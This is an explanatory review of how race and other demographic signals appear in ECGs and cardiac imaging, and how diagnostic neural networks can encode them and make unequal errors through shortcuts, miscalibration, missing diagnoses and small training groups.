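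These figures are strong evidence that "Black" is too broad a category for setting normal limits. The evidence that geography is the better explanation is weaker. One regional study found the exempted pattern in 5.3% of West African athletes, but studies in Ghana and Nigeria, both in West Africa, found it in about 30%. Region cannot explain a nearly sixfold difference within the same region, and differences in definitions, age or training are more likely causes. The reviewers also searched only one database, did not formally assess the quality of the studies, and did not test statistically whether geography predicts ECG patterns better than race.

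Researchers also disagree about whether the differences are inherited. *Evaluation of left ventricular remodelling in young Afro-Caribbean athletes* favours a genetic explanation because early repolarization and inverted T waves are also more common in sedentary Black people. This is good evidence that training isn't the whole explanation, but shared diets, stresses or illnesses could also contribute. In a study of athletes with one Black and one white parent, 8.6% had inverted T waves, compared with 12.6% of Black athletes and 2.3% of white athletes. An inherited pattern would probably produce an intermediate rate like this, but family environment could have a similar effect.

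The disagreement affects which reference values doctors should use. Zheng and colleagues propose separate normal ranges for each race. The 2025 athlete review instead suggests considering continental origin, body measurements and social conditions. Separate ranges could reduce false alarms, but a range based on African Americans might fit Nigerians poorly. Nigerian diagnostic centres use reference values from Europe and North America, according to *Sex and Age Differences in Electrocardiographic Parameters Among Adults With Normal ECGs*, a 2026 study from Owerri.

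### Genetic ancestry

Ancestry studies use DNA to try to separate inherited causes from social ones. Alame and colleagues estimated African ancestry for 1,251 Black and 826 white participants in the Dallas Heart Study. It averaged 86% among the Black participants, according to UT Southwestern, which ran the study. Race and ancestry each predicted ECG voltage after adjustment for age, sex, blood pressure, blood pressure drugs and body composition. When the researchers included both in the same model, ancestry still predicted voltage but race did not.

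This comparison is less decisive than it seems, because most Black participants had a high proportion of African ancestry and most white participants presumably had very little, so race and ancestry carry nearly the same information. Ancestry also varies among people in the same racial category, which may be enough to make it the stronger predictor in a model that includes both.

Comparing Black participants with one another is more informative because they share the same racial label. Those with more African ancestry had higher voltages, but the evidence was modest (P = 0.04). The reported coefficient was 0.05, the same as for two measurements of the heart's shape that use different units, so it is probably standardised. If so, ancestry would account for less than 1% of the variation in voltage among them.

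Dumitrescu, Restrepo and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a phenome-wide catalog of human clinical traits impacted by genetic ancestry*, looked at 36 traits in 11,166 African American patients at Vanderbilt University's medical centre in Tennessee. Only QRS duration, which was measured in just 837 of the patients, was significantly associated with ancestry. They estimated that it would be 8 ms longer in a person with entirely European ancestry than in one with entirely African ancestry. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, report longer QRS durations in African Americans than in white people.

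Few patients were near either extreme of European ancestry. The middle half spanned only about 13 percentage points, which corresponds to a difference of about 1 ms in QRS duration. Ancestry accounted for roughly 2% of the variation. The analysis did not adjust for age, sex or body size, so even this small association may have other causes.

Ancestry can also reflect social circumstances. Of the Vanderbilt patients with less than 5% European ancestry, 44 had a recorded country of origin, and at least 25 of these came from African countries. Immigrants may differ from African Americans born in the United States in diet, income and medical history. Among people born in the United States, ancestry may be associated with skin colour, and so with exposure to discrimination, or with where a family has lived. These circumstances could raise blood pressure for decades and thicken the heart, and adjusting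 for blood pressure at a single examination would not fully remove the effect. Mark Drazner, the Dallas study's senior author, said that the basis of the racial differences "remains uncertain" and that the relative contributions of genes and environment are unknown.

Local ancestry, the ancestry of a particular stretch of DNA, can help separate genetic from social explanations more clearly than overall ancestry can. A person with 80% African ancestry overall may have inherited a particular gene from either African or European ancestors, largely by chance. If people with the African-derived copy had shorter QRS complexes than others with the same overall ancestry, social conditions would be an unlikely explanation. Dumitrescu and colleagues tested the region around *SCN10A*, a gene that affects conduction in the heart, and found no association between local ancestry and QRS duration. Their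 data were too sparse to test the rest of the genome this way.

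## Predicting race from the ECG, and where the signal comes from

No single ECG measurement separates racial groups well, but a network can combine many small differences. *Beyond Racial Categorization in Sports Cardiology* reports that, in one group of professional American football players, 85% of African American players and 65% of white players had an abnormal finding, although no specific abnormality differed significantly between them. If 18 measurements were independent and followed bell curves, each with an AUC of only 0.60, their combined AUC would be 0.86.

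Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, reported roughly the same figure for a network that distinguishes healthy Black people from healthy white people. They attribute the signal to social and environmental conditions rather than to genes. There is good evidence that the network can predict race, but much weaker evidence about what causes the signal. Genes, growth, body size, living conditions and recording equipment could all contribute.

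### The Mass General Brigham study

The study appeared in *npj Cardiovascular Health* under a title beginning "Non-genetic factors determine deep learning identified ECG differences". Its senior author, Antonis Armoundas, describes it in Mass General Brigham's *Research Spotlight*. The team started with about 10 million ECGs from about 1.76 million people, recorded at Mass General Brigham hospitals between 1971 and 2021. They kept only people without heart or brain disease, so that the network could not rely on heart conditions that are more common in one racial group. They also balanced the data during training. Otherwise, because 90% of the archive was white, a network could be right 90% of the time by always predicting "white".

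The team then trained convolutional networks to predict whether each person identified as Black or white. Armoundas says the best one was correct "more than 86% of the time" and did about equally well in men and women.

This figure is probably an AUC of 0.86 rather than an accuracy of 86%. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the paper, gives it as an AUC of 86.17%, plus or minus 0.34. A network with an AUC of 0.86 classifies only about 78% of people correctly if the two groups are the same size and their scores follow bell curves of equal width.

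The summary also reports results by the income of the area where people lived, and these support the same reading.

| Area | Score for white people | Score for Black people |
|---|---|---|
| High-income | 79.5% | 82.1% |
| Low-income | 66.4% | 79.9% |

OwnYourAI also labels these four figures as AUCs, but they are probably the share of each group that the network classified correctly. An AUC compares pairs of one Black and one white person, so within each type of area it should be the same for both groups. If the figures are shares, an overall accuracy of 86% would be higher than the accuracy in any of the four groups, while 78% would fall within their range. On this reading, the network would have misclassified about a third of white people from low-income areas as Black, compared with a fifth of those from high-income areas.

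The QRS complex contributed most to the predictions, according to Grad-CAM, a method that estimates how strongly each part of the input affected a network's output. Grad-CAM can be unreliable, but this result fits the higher QRS voltage that Walsh and colleagues describe in healthy Black adults. The network is probably using the height or shape of the complex more than its duration, which hardly differed by race in *Electrocardiographic Findings in Brazilian Adults without Heart Disease*.

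According to OwnYourAI, the AUC rose with age, from 0.59 at birth (not far above chance) to 0.84 at age 18. The researchers mainly cite this rise and the results by income as evidence for a non-genetic cause. Both sets of figures come from OwnYourAI, which sells AI consulting, so they deserve some caution, although Armoundas describes the same two patterns without giving numbers.

### What the accuracy means for an individual patient

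Even a network with a high AUC can be a poor guide to one person's race, because the chance that its prediction is right also depends on how common each group is. Suppose a network has a sensitivity and specificity of 75%, which is close to what the Mayo study's AUC of 0.84 for Black patients would allow. A hospital runs it on 10,000 patients, 4% of whom belong to the group. The network flags 300 of the 400 people in the group, but also 2,400 of the 9,600 others, so only 11% of the 2,700 flagged patients belong to the group.

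| Group's share of patients | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged patients who belong to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 300 | 2,400 | 11% |
| 14% | 1,050 | 2,150 | 33% |
| 50% | 3,750 | 1,250 | 75% |

The network's accuracy is far more impressive in a balanced test than in a hospital with few patients from the group. Where 4% of patients belong to the group, someone who always answered "not in the group" would be right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the network.

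A stricter threshold helps only partly. If the hospital set it to wrongly flag just 1% of the other patients, the network would find about 16% of the group, again assuming bell curves. That would be 66 correct flags and 96 wrong ones, so most flagged patients would still belong to other groups.

The signal could still cause harm. Even if a diagnostic network couldn't identify anyone's race with confidence, slightly raising or lowering its risk scores in response to a weak racial signal could change how many people in each group crossed a threshold.

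### How a skewed sample can create a racial signal

A network can predict race well without detecting anything specific to race. If one racial group in the data is older, has more men or has more kidney disease, the network can learn to recognise those differences, called confounders, instead. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) used ultrasound videos of the heart to show how large this effect can be.

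The researchers trained networks on videos from 30,762 patients at Cedars-Sinai. Using the view that shows all four chambers, the networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.84, but race with an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.60, depending on which group they had to distinguish from the rest. The researchers then selected patients so that race and sex were correlated. At a skew of 80%, for example, 80% of the white patients were men and 80% of the other patients were women.

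A network that recognised sex perfectly could then predict race from sex alone, by labelling every man white and every woman non-white. It would be right for 80% of each group, with an AUC of 0.80. Real networks recognise sex less than perfectly, so their AUCs would be lower. As the skew approached 100%, the AUC for race rose to about 0.84. When Duffy and colleagues skewed the groups by age instead, with 65 as the dividing line, it rose to about 0.85. These figures match the networks' AUCs for predicting sex and age.

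A score obtained this way holds only if the test patients are skewed in the same way as the training patients. In a test group with equal shares of men and women in each racial category, a network that recognised only sex would predict race no better than chance. The reverse experiment also supports the researchers' explanation. When they skewed race while training networks to predict sex or age, the AUCs barely changed, staying between 0.80 and 0.84, because race was too hard to detect in the videos to be a useful shortcut for predicting either.

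Ordinary hospital data is much less skewed than this. At Cedars-Sinai, 58.5% of white patients and 54.1% of Black patients were men, so even a network that recognised sex perfectly could use it to separate the two groups with an AUC of only 0.52. The groups differed more in illness. Chronic kidney disease was recorded in 41% of Black patients and 25% of white patients, and diabetes in 34% and 23%. A simple model that used only such diagnoses separated white patients from the rest with an AUC of 0.62, slightly better than the video network's 0.59. The video network may have relied on signs of these illnesses, but the comparison cannot show that it did.

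Duffy and colleagues conclude that echocardiograms do not reliably reveal race, which is a slightly stronger claim than their results support. Combining four views of the heart gave an AUC of 0.71 for white patients and 0.72 for Black patients. Networks trained at Stanford scored 0.71 to 0.74 there and 0.63 to 0.71 on Cedars-Sinai patients. Confounders may explain much of this performance, but the study could not remove all of them to measure what remained.

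The result may not fully apply to the ECG. Duffy and colleagues point out that standard ultrasound measurements differ little by race, whereas studies of healthy adults have repeatedly found differences in ECG voltage. ECGs therefore contain more racial differences for a network to detect, even in a well-matched sample. But the experiment does show why the AUC for race means little until researchers report how else the groups differed.

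### Race from four vital signs

Matching patients by age, sex and illness does not always remove the signal. In *Bias in vital signs*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the recorded race or ethnicity of intensive care patients from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. They used a database covering 208 US hospitals and matched 844 Black patients with 844 white patients by age, sex, reason for admission and severity of illness.

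Their best model, which combined many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.74. The AUC was 0.78 in a smaller group of 1,064 patients matched exactly by age, so the small age differences left by the original matching did not explain the model's performance. The AUC was also 0.74 for distinguishing Hispanic from Black patients, and 0.67 for distinguishing Hispanic from white patients.

Part of the signal came from the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Skin colour affects its readings. Velichkovska and colleagues compared them with measurements from a tube placed in an artery, which do not depend on skin colour. The median oximeter reading was 99% in Black patients and 98% in white patients, while the arterial measurements were almost the same in the two groups, at 97.6% and 97.4%.

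| Measurements used, along with heart rate and breathing rate | AUC, Black vs white patients |
|---|---|
| Oxygen from a pulse oximeter | 0.72 |
| Oxygen from an artery | 0.60 |
| Blood pressure from an arm cuff | 0.64 |
| Blood pressure from an artery | 0.63 |

Replacing the oximeter reading with the arterial measurement removed about half of the signal above chance. The type of blood pressure measurement made almost no difference. How often staff measured the vital signs, which might have reflected unequal treatment, predicted race with an AUC of only 0.57.

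The signal nearly disappeared in patients with heart failure, where no model scored above 0.57. Severe illness or its treatment may hide whatever the models detect in other patients, though a small sample could also explain the result. The researchers did not list the hospital among the features they matched, so some of the remaining signal could come from differences in equipment or care between hospitals.

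An ECG does not use light, so skin colour should not affect it in this way. But an ECG machine also filters the signal before storing it, and the position of the electrodes changes the shape of the waves. If hospitals that treat more Black patients use different machines or place electrodes differently, a network could learn to predict race from these differences.

### What the ECG evidence rules out

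The Mass General Brigham results make some confounders unlikely. Sex cannot account for the signal, because the network did about equally well within each sex. Age cannot account for all of it, because the AUC was already 0.84 among 18-year-olds. Few people that age have chronic kidney disease or long-standing high blood pressure, so illness is also a poor explanation for the signal in that group.

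Illness could matter more in older adults. A filter for healthy people can exclude only diagnosed diseases, and people with poor access to doctors have fewer diagnoses on record. If Black patients had more undiagnosed high blood pressure than white patients, the "healthy" Black group would include more people with thickened hearts. The filter that Armoundas describes covers heart and brain disease but not, for instance, diabetes.

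Other explanations remain open. Neither Mass General Brigham nor OwnYourAI mentions a comparison of people matched by body size, hospital or machine.

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Similar performance in men and women | Very little |
| Age | An AUC of 0.84 at age 18 | A contribution in groups of mixed ages |
| Illness | Exclusion of people with heart or brain disease | Undiagnosed heart disease and illnesses outside the filter |
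| Body size | None described | Differences in weight, chest shape or muscle |
| Hospital | None described | Local equipment or electrode placement |
| Machine and year | None described | Changes in technology between 1971 and 2021 |

The archive's fifty-year span could be a particular problem. Over that time, Massachusetts became more racially diverse and hospitals replaced their ECG machines. Unless the researchers balanced the groups by year, Black patients' ECGs would probably be more recent on average, and a network could predict race partly from differences between older and newer machines.

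The network's AUC was only 0.59 in newborns, which is some evidence that it didn't rely mainly on differences between machines or hospitals, because those clues should have been available in babies too. But a few maternity and children's units may have recorded most of the babies' ECGs on similar equipment, which would have removed those clues. Comparing patients at the same hospital, on the same model of machine and in the same year would be a better test.

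The best evidence on body size comes from the Dallas Heart Study, where race still predicted ECG voltage after adjustment for body composition. Body size is therefore unlikely to explain the whole voltage difference, but the researchers did not test a network that predicts race.

The Mayo race classifier leaves these questions open. Its patients had all had echocardiograms, usually because a doctor suspected a heart problem, so differences in illness could have contributed more to the signal there than at Mass General Brigham. None of these ECG studies clearly rules out all four of hospital, machine, body size and illness as sources of the signal.

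### Whether the signal is genetic

Sartor, Raimo and colleagues describe race as a stand-in for a mixture of genetic, bodily, environmental and social factors in *Race and Ethnicity in ECG-Based Arrhythmia Detection*. The Mass General Brigham researchers favour social and environmental explanations for the racial signal. They present this as a finding in their paper's title, but Armoundas says more cautiously in the interview that such factors "may influence" the signal. They reason that inherited differences should be present at birth, whereas the signal was weak in newborns and grew with age.

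Inherited differences can, however, first appear years after birth. Chromosomes determine sex before birth, for example, but many of its effects on the ECG appear at puberty. *Artificial Intelligence Enhanced Electrocardiogram Analysis for Age and Sex Classification in Youth* tested this on 29,408 normal ECGs from people aged one day to 21 years. The AUC for predicting sex was between 0.65 and 0.82 in children up to age 12, and 0.95 in teenagers and young adults. Someone applying the race study's reasoning to these results could wrongly conclude that most of the sex difference in the ECG is social.

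A newborn's ECG also contains less information for a network to use. Before birth, the right ventricle does much of the pumping, and at birth it is about as thick as the left. The left ventricle comes to dominate the tracing as the child grows. An inherited tendency towards a thicker left ventricle, or towards a body shape that increases voltage at the skin, might therefore have little effect on a baby's QRS complex but a clear effect on an adult's.

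A network trained mostly on adults could also fail on newborns because their ECGs look different. In the sex-prediction study, the researchers avoided this problem by training and testing a separate network for each age group. The race signal in newborns would be easier to interpret if it came from a network trained on a large enough set of newborns alone.

The AUC at 18 was already close to the overall figure of 0.86, so most of the rise seems to happen during childhood and adolescence, when the heart and chest are growing. This fits poorly with the version of the social explanation in which decades of stress, poor diet and untreated high blood pressure produce most of the signal, because the AUC should then keep rising through middle age. Childhood conditions could still be responsible, since nutrition, weight and exercise all affect a growing heart.

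Studies of young athletes also find differences before adulthood. *Racial disparities in electrical and structural cardiac adaptation among adolescent athletes* (Kaddoura, Al-Tamimi and Pieles, 2025) found that Black adolescents had thicker heart walls and more often had inverted T waves and delayed conduction between the atria and the ventricles. These findings support an early origin for part of the signal, but the cause could be inheritance or upbringing.

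An AUC of 0.59 is slightly above chance (0.5). If it is accurate, a small difference already exists at birth. That difference need not be genetic, because a mother's health and living conditions affect the baby before birth.

The income results are better evidence for a social influence, since genes alone would not obviously make white people from poorer areas harder to classify. Their ECGs may look more like those of Black patients because both groups are more exposed to stress, pollution or poor diet. But the cause could also be that white people in poorer areas are heavier or have more undiagnosed disease. They may also attend hospitals with a larger share of Black patients, so a network that had learned to recognise those hospitals' machines would misclassify them more often.

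Income seems to explain little of what distinguishes Black people's ECGs. The network misclassified 18% of Black people from high-income areas as white, compared with 20% of those from low-income areas. If low income itself produced the pattern that the network associates with Black patients, the high-income group should have been misclassified as white more often, but the difference was in the opposite direction and well within the margin of error. This doesn't rule out other social causes, such as discrimination, which can affect people at any income.

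Area income is also a coarse measure. Thousands of people with very different incomes can share a ZIP code, and a person's current address reveals little about their childhood. Errors of this kind usually make a real effect look smaller, so the income results do not rule out a larger social contribution. But the results give only limited support to Armoundas's suggestion that risk calculations should use a measure of social deprivation instead of race, because a measure of local income would not capture most of the difference this network detects. There may still be good reasons for that change.

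Genes influence the ECG. *Deep representation learning of electrocardiogram reveals biological insights in cardiac phenotypes* used a neural network to summarise the shape of UK Biobank volunteers' ECGs in 32 numbers, and found DNA variants associated with those numbers in 170 regions of the genome, 29 of them new. Such results explain differences between individuals in one population, but they do not show why two populations differ. Height, for example, is strongly heritable within a country, yet the difference in average height between a well-fed population and a malnourished one may be entirely due to food.

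The ancestry studies address the difference between groups more directly. Among Black participants in Dallas, African ancestry was weakly linked to ECG voltage, which suggests that the signal is at least partly genetic, unless ancestry is a proxy for social conditions. The weakness of the link doesn't rule out a larger genetic difference between groups, because nearly all of these participants had a high proportion of African ancestry and so varied little in it. A mixture of genetic and non-genetic causes seems more likely than either alone, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

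Researchers could investigate the source of the signal by applying a race-prediction network to people whose DNA and life history they know. If the network gave higher "Black" scores to Black patients with more African ancestry, even after adjustment for body size, income and country of birth, genes would be a more likely source. Local ancestry, meaning the ancestry of particular segments of the genome, would provide a stronger test of genetic influence. Comparing people of similar ancestry who grew up in different countries would test the influence of childhood conditions.

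A study of elite male footballers in England, described by the European Society of Cardiology, may already have suitable data. It grouped players who identified as Black by the region their ancestors came from. All the players had an ECG and an ultrasound scan in the same screening programme between 2017 and 2024. If a network trained in Massachusetts gave these groups very different scores, it would be detecting something more specific than the category "Black".

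## When encoded demographics lead to unequal errors, and when they do not

The racial signal in the ECG, whatever its source, matters for a patient's care only if it leads a diagnostic network to make different mistakes. The table lists five causes of unequal errors and whether each depends on the network encoding demographics.

| Cause | ECG example | Must the network encode the attribute? |
|---|---|---|
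| Demographic shortcut | Older-looking ECGs get high scores for atrial fibrillation | Yes |
| Disease or harmless patterns that look different | A raised ST segment that is normal in many Black men | No, and encoding it may help |
| Different disease frequency | Heart failure is more common in one group | Yes, or it must encode risk factors that differ between the groups |
| Diagnoses missing from the training data | Doctors never recorded some patients' atrial fibrillation | Usually |
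| Few training cases | The data include few Asian patients with heart failure | No |

### Age as a shortcut

Because atrial fibrillation becomes more common with age, a network trained to find hidden cases could do well by giving high scores to older-looking ECGs. Dupulthys, Dujardin and colleagues (2023) examined this at a Belgian hospital in *Single-lead electrocardiogram Artificial Intelligence model with risk factors detects atrial fibrillation*. They selected patients in much the same way as the Mayo study of hidden atrial fibrillation. In the test set, the median age was 76 for patients with the arrhythmia and 57 for the others. A network that received the twelve-lead ECG had an AUC of 0.84, while a simple model that used only risk factors, mainly age, reached 0.86.

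The researchers also built a test set in which each patient with atrial fibrillation was matched with four controls of the same sex and a similar age. On this set, the network's AUC fell to 0.76 and the simple model's to 0.65. The features the network had learned correlated more strongly with age than with the arrhythmia.

The fall in AUC from 0.84 to 0.76 probably overstates the effect of the shortcut. Another network, trained on matched patients so that it could not learn to rely on age, also did better on the unmatched test set (0.81) than on the matched one (0.76), perhaps because healthy young people are easier to distinguish from patients with atrial fibrillation. Both networks ranked the matched patients equally well, so the shortcut seems to have raised the overall AUC without worsening comparisons between people of the same age.

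A shortcut like this can still make errors unequal. If a network raises the score when an ECG looks old, it will flag more healthy older people and miss more younger people with the arrhythmia. According to Dupulthys and colleagues, the Mayo network detected a larger share of cases in older patients but also raised more false alarms among them.

Age is a real risk factor, so it is not necessarily a mistake for a network to use it. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, call the use of an attribute a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving accuracy.

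### Different patterns and a shared threshold

The same disease can look different on the ECG in different groups, and so can a healthy heart. In the ARIC study, an ST elevation of 180 microvolts in V2 or V3 was within the normal range for Black men but above it for white men. Chen and Seita (2026) point out in *TIBECG* that the usual limits in these leads also depend on age. A network that could not distinguish these groups would have to treat the same elevation the same way in everyone, so it would raise more false alarms in the group with higher normal values or miss more heart attacks in the others. In this case, encoding demographics could make errors more equal.

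Such differences may shift one group's scores without changing the ranking within the group. Suppose a network has an AUC of 0.84 in both group A and group B, but everyone in group B scores 0.4 standard deviations lower than a comparable person in group A. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.84 means that people with the disease average 1.41 standard deviations higher than people without it. A hospital sets one threshold for both groups, halfway between the average scores of people with and without the disease in group A.

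| | Average score with the disease | Average score without it | Threshold | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1.41 | 0 | 0.70 | 24% | 24% |
| Group B | 1.01 | −0.40 | 0.70 | 38% | 13.5% |

In group A, the threshold is 0.70 standard deviations below the average score of people with the disease, and 24% of a bell curve lies below that point. In group B, it is 0.30 standard deviations below their average, and 38% of the curve lies below it. Out of 1,000 people with the disease in each group, the network would miss about 240 in group A and 380 in group B. Healthy people in group B would have fewer false alarms than those in group A.

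Lowering the threshold to 0.30 for group B would make both error rates 24% in both groups. A hospital could fairly easily set separate thresholds by sex or age. Thresholds by race would be harder to justify, because racial categories are inconsistent and ECGs vary so much within each category.

### Why calibration conflicts with equal error rates

Disease rates can also differ between groups. Patel and colleagues studied 187,694 patients with high blood pressure or a previous heart attack. Over a median follow-up of about two and a half years, 16.35% of Black patients, 10.38% of white patients and 7.04% of Asian patients developed heart failure.

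If a network detected 80% of future heart failure cases in each group and correctly cleared 80% of the other patients, its error rates would be equal across groups. But about 44% of the flagged Black patients would develop heart failure, compared with 32% of the flagged white patients and 23% of the flagged Asian patients. A single risk estimate for every positive result would therefore be too low for Black patients or too high for Asian patients.

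Calibrating the network separately in each group would fix this, but it would generally make the error rates unequal. In a calibrated group, the average predicted risk must equal the frequency of the disease, *p*. If people who develop the disease have an average predicted risk of *m*, and the others have an average of *n*, then:

*p* = *p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × *n*

Suppose *m* is 30% for both Black and white patients. With the frequencies above, *n* has to be 13.7% for Black patients and 8.1% for white patients. Black patients who stay healthy would therefore have higher predicted risks than white patients who stay healthy, and at some thresholds they would have more false alarms. Equal error rates at every threshold would require *m* and *n* to be the same in both groups. Under the equation, that is possible only if *p* is also the same, or if the network is perfect, with *m* at 100% and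 *n* at zero. The error rates could still match at a single threshold by chance.

The conflict can be large. If a network had an AUC of 0.84 and perfect calibration in both groups, and its scores followed bell curves, the difference in heart failure frequency alone would put white patients' scores 0.37 standard deviations below Black patients' scores, almost the same shift as in the example of groups A and B. A clinic that flagged everyone with a risk above 16% would miss 24% of the Black patients who went on to develop heart failure and 37% of the white patients who did. To miss 24% in both groups, it would have to flag white patients with a risk above about 10%. It would then give a follow-up test to a white patient with a 13% risk but not to a Black patient with the same risk.

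To produce such a shift, the network must encode race or something associated with it, such as signs of high blood pressure. Whether the shift is unfair depends partly on the purpose of the score. If a scan is worth doing above a certain risk, calibration seems more important than equal error rates, because it gives patients with the same risk the same care. But this assumes that the recorded frequencies are correct. If doctors have missed more cases in one group, a network calibrated to their records will underestimate that group's risk.

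### Diagnoses missing from the training data

Women and patients from ethnic minorities are more likely to have a missed or delayed diagnosis of cardiovascular disease, according to *Artificial intelligence bias in the prediction and detection of cardiovascular disease* (Mihan, Pandey and Van Spall, 2024). Atrial fibrillation is especially easy to miss in people who rarely see a doctor, because they have few chances to get an ECG during an episode. Dupulthys and colleagues cite an estimate that about 13% of atrial fibrillation cases go undiagnosed.

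When diagnoses are missing more often in one group, a network can learn to give that group lower risk scores. Suppose that in two groups of equal size, 20% of people with a certain ECG pattern have a disease, but doctors record every case in one group and only half the cases in the other. A network that can tell the groups apart will learn to predict a risk of 20% for the first group and 10% for the second. If it can't tell them apart, it will predict 15% for everyone, which is too low by the same amount for both groups.

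A network can make unequal errors even if it encodes no information about which group a patient belongs to. If doctors tend to miss mild cases, a network trained on their diagnoses may learn that mild signs are harmless. It could then make more errors in the group with more missed cases.

The same gaps in the records can hide the problem during testing. Suppose 100 people in a group have the disease but only 60 have a diagnosis on record. The network flags 48 of those 60 and 20 of the 40 without a diagnosis. A study that relied on the records would report a false-negative rate of 20%, but the true rate would be 32%. For a low ejection fraction, echocardiograms give more reliable labels than diagnosis codes, but they help only if doctors order them equally readily for every group.

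### Few training cases and the heart MRI evidence

A large dataset can still contain few examples of a disease in a particular group. The percentages Patel and colleagues report imply about 15,200 white patients with heart failure, 3,000 Black patients and 400 Asian patients. A network trained on these data would learn mainly what heart failure looks like in white patients. This would do little harm if the disease changed everyone's ECG in the same way, but it could cause errors if the signs differed between groups. These errors could occur even if the network did not encode race. However, a group with fewer examples does not always get less accurate predictions, since all of Patel and colleagues' models ranked Black patients more accurately than white patients.

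Heart MRI provides a clearer example. In *Fairness in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues (2022) trained a network to outline the heart's chambers and muscle in scans of UK Biobank volunteers. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is 100% if the network's outline matches an expert's perfectly and 0% if the two do not overlap.

| Group | People in the training data | People in the test data | Average Dice score |
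|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3,570 | 1,025 | 92.4% |
| Asian | 313 | 83 | 88.3% |
| Black | 190 | 47 | 86.0% |
| Other | 144 | 34 | 86.0% |
| Mixed | 136 | 34 | 84.5% |
| Chinese | 87 | 27 | 83.8% |

Accuracy tended to be lower for groups with fewer people in the training data. The data were almost balanced by sex, and the scores for men and women were nearly identical (91.4% and 91.3%). The less accurate outlines also led to less accurate measurements. The network's estimates of ejection fraction were off by an average of 2.1 percentage points for white volunteers, 3.3 for Black volunteers and 4.0 for Asian volunteers.

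Differences in disease frequency and missed diagnoses are unlikely to explain the gap, because the volunteers had no known heart disease, the network did not diagnose anything, and the experts who drew the reference outlines did not know anyone's race. Age, body size, blood pressure and other measured factors did not explain it either. The most likely cause is therefore the small number of training scans, combined with some difference between the groups' images.

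Later work on white and Black UK Biobank volunteers found that segmentation networks of this kind did encode race. The information about race came mostly from areas outside the heart, such as fat under the skin. Cropping the scans tightly around the heart reduced the accuracy of race prediction almost to chance. Training the segmentation networks on cropped scans reduced the racial gap in segmentation accuracy but did not eliminate it. An ECG has no equivalent crop, because the tissues around the heart affect the voltages throughout the tracing.

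### What a linear probe can and cannot show

A linear probe is the easiest available test, but it detects only whether a model encodes demographics. Earlier research mentioned by Duffy and colleagues found that networks could accurately predict race from chest X-rays, chest CT scans and mammograms. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* applied linear probes to three pretrained image models, none of them built to predict demographics. On CheXpert chest X-rays, the AUCs were 0.68 to 0.78 for race, 0.78 to 0.90 for age and 0.89 to almost 1.00 for sex.

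Radiologists seem unable to see some of this information in X-rays. In a sample of 480 patients, the model tested in *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) predicted age and race from the X-rays much better than three radiologists did. A doctor checking the model's diagnoses might therefore not notice if it relied on race.

*Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals* (2023) used linear probes to predict age, sex and body mass index from a model's representation of ECGs recorded by wearable devices. Chen and Seita found that a diagnostic network's outputs can carry demographic information too. They trained networks to score single-lead ECGs for eight abnormalities and for normal rhythm, then tried to predict each patient's sex from the nine scores alone. The typical AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.79 when they used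 the full tracing from the same lead.

This leakage does not show that the networks used sex as a shortcut. If a conduction fault is more common in men, even a perfect diagnosis of that fault gives some information about the patient's sex. Removing all information about sex from the scores would then make some diagnoses wrong.

### Changing how much a network encodes

Brown and colleagues use their shortcut test to examine whether a network's errors become more unequal when it encodes an attribute more strongly. They add a second output to a diagnostic network, for instance one that predicts age. Training normally adjusts the shared layers to improve both outputs. They vary how strongly the age output influences these layers, or reverse its influence so that the layers become worse at predicting age. This produces a series of networks that encode different amounts of age information. They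 then measure how accurately each network predicts age and how much its error rates vary with age.

Researchers trained 125 networks to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. Networks that encoded more age information tended to have less equal error rates, but the rank correlation was only 0.22. (A rank correlation of 0 means no consistent relationship, and 1 means that the two always rise together.) The researchers then removed some patients from the training data so that people with an effusion were about 11 years older than those without, and the correlation rose to 0.67. When they instead balanced the ages of the two groups, the correlation was no longer statistically significant.

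Comparing these datasets shows that a probe reveals little about fairness. Some networks trained on the balanced data could predict age as well as some trained on the skewed data, with average errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Yet the diagnostic performance of these networks differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and 47% per decade after skewed training.

In another experiment, the researchers found a racial shortcut in networks that detected an enlarged heart from chest X-rays. Networks that encoded race more strongly tended to have less equal error rates (correlation 0.47). Removing the shortcut did not necessarily reduce accuracy, since some networks had more equal error rates than the original and were at least as accurate.

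An acne detector encoded age and was much less likely to recognise acne in older people, but reducing the age information did not clearly make its errors more equal. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut did not cause the unequal errors. This is plausible, but a small shortcut may still have contributed. The correlation of 0.18 narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.07) and was not much weaker than the 0.22 they accepted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion.

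### Erasing an attribute

Concept erasure changes a finished model's representation instead of retraining the model. Researchers can find the direction associated with age by subtracting the average representation of younger patients from that of older patients. They then remove the part of each patient's representation that lies along this direction:

new representation = old representation − (old representation · *d*) *d*

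Here, *d* is the age direction, with length 1, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If a patient's representation is (2, 1) and *d* is (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component in the age direction. Real representations have hundreds of numbers. The researchers then train a new diagnostic layer on the altered representations and see how its accuracy and errors change.

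*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* used a more thorough form of erasure to remove age, sex and race together from models of chest X-rays. The study then measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with a disease whom the models classified as healthy. The table shows how many percentage points higher this share was in each group than in patients aged 60 to 80 or, for the comparison by race, than in white patients.

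| Patients | Pretrained model | Gap before erasure | Gap after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | BiomedCLIP | 16.7 | 5.4 |
| Under 40 | RAD-DINO | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| 40 to 60 | BiomedCLIP | 8.6 | 3.5 |
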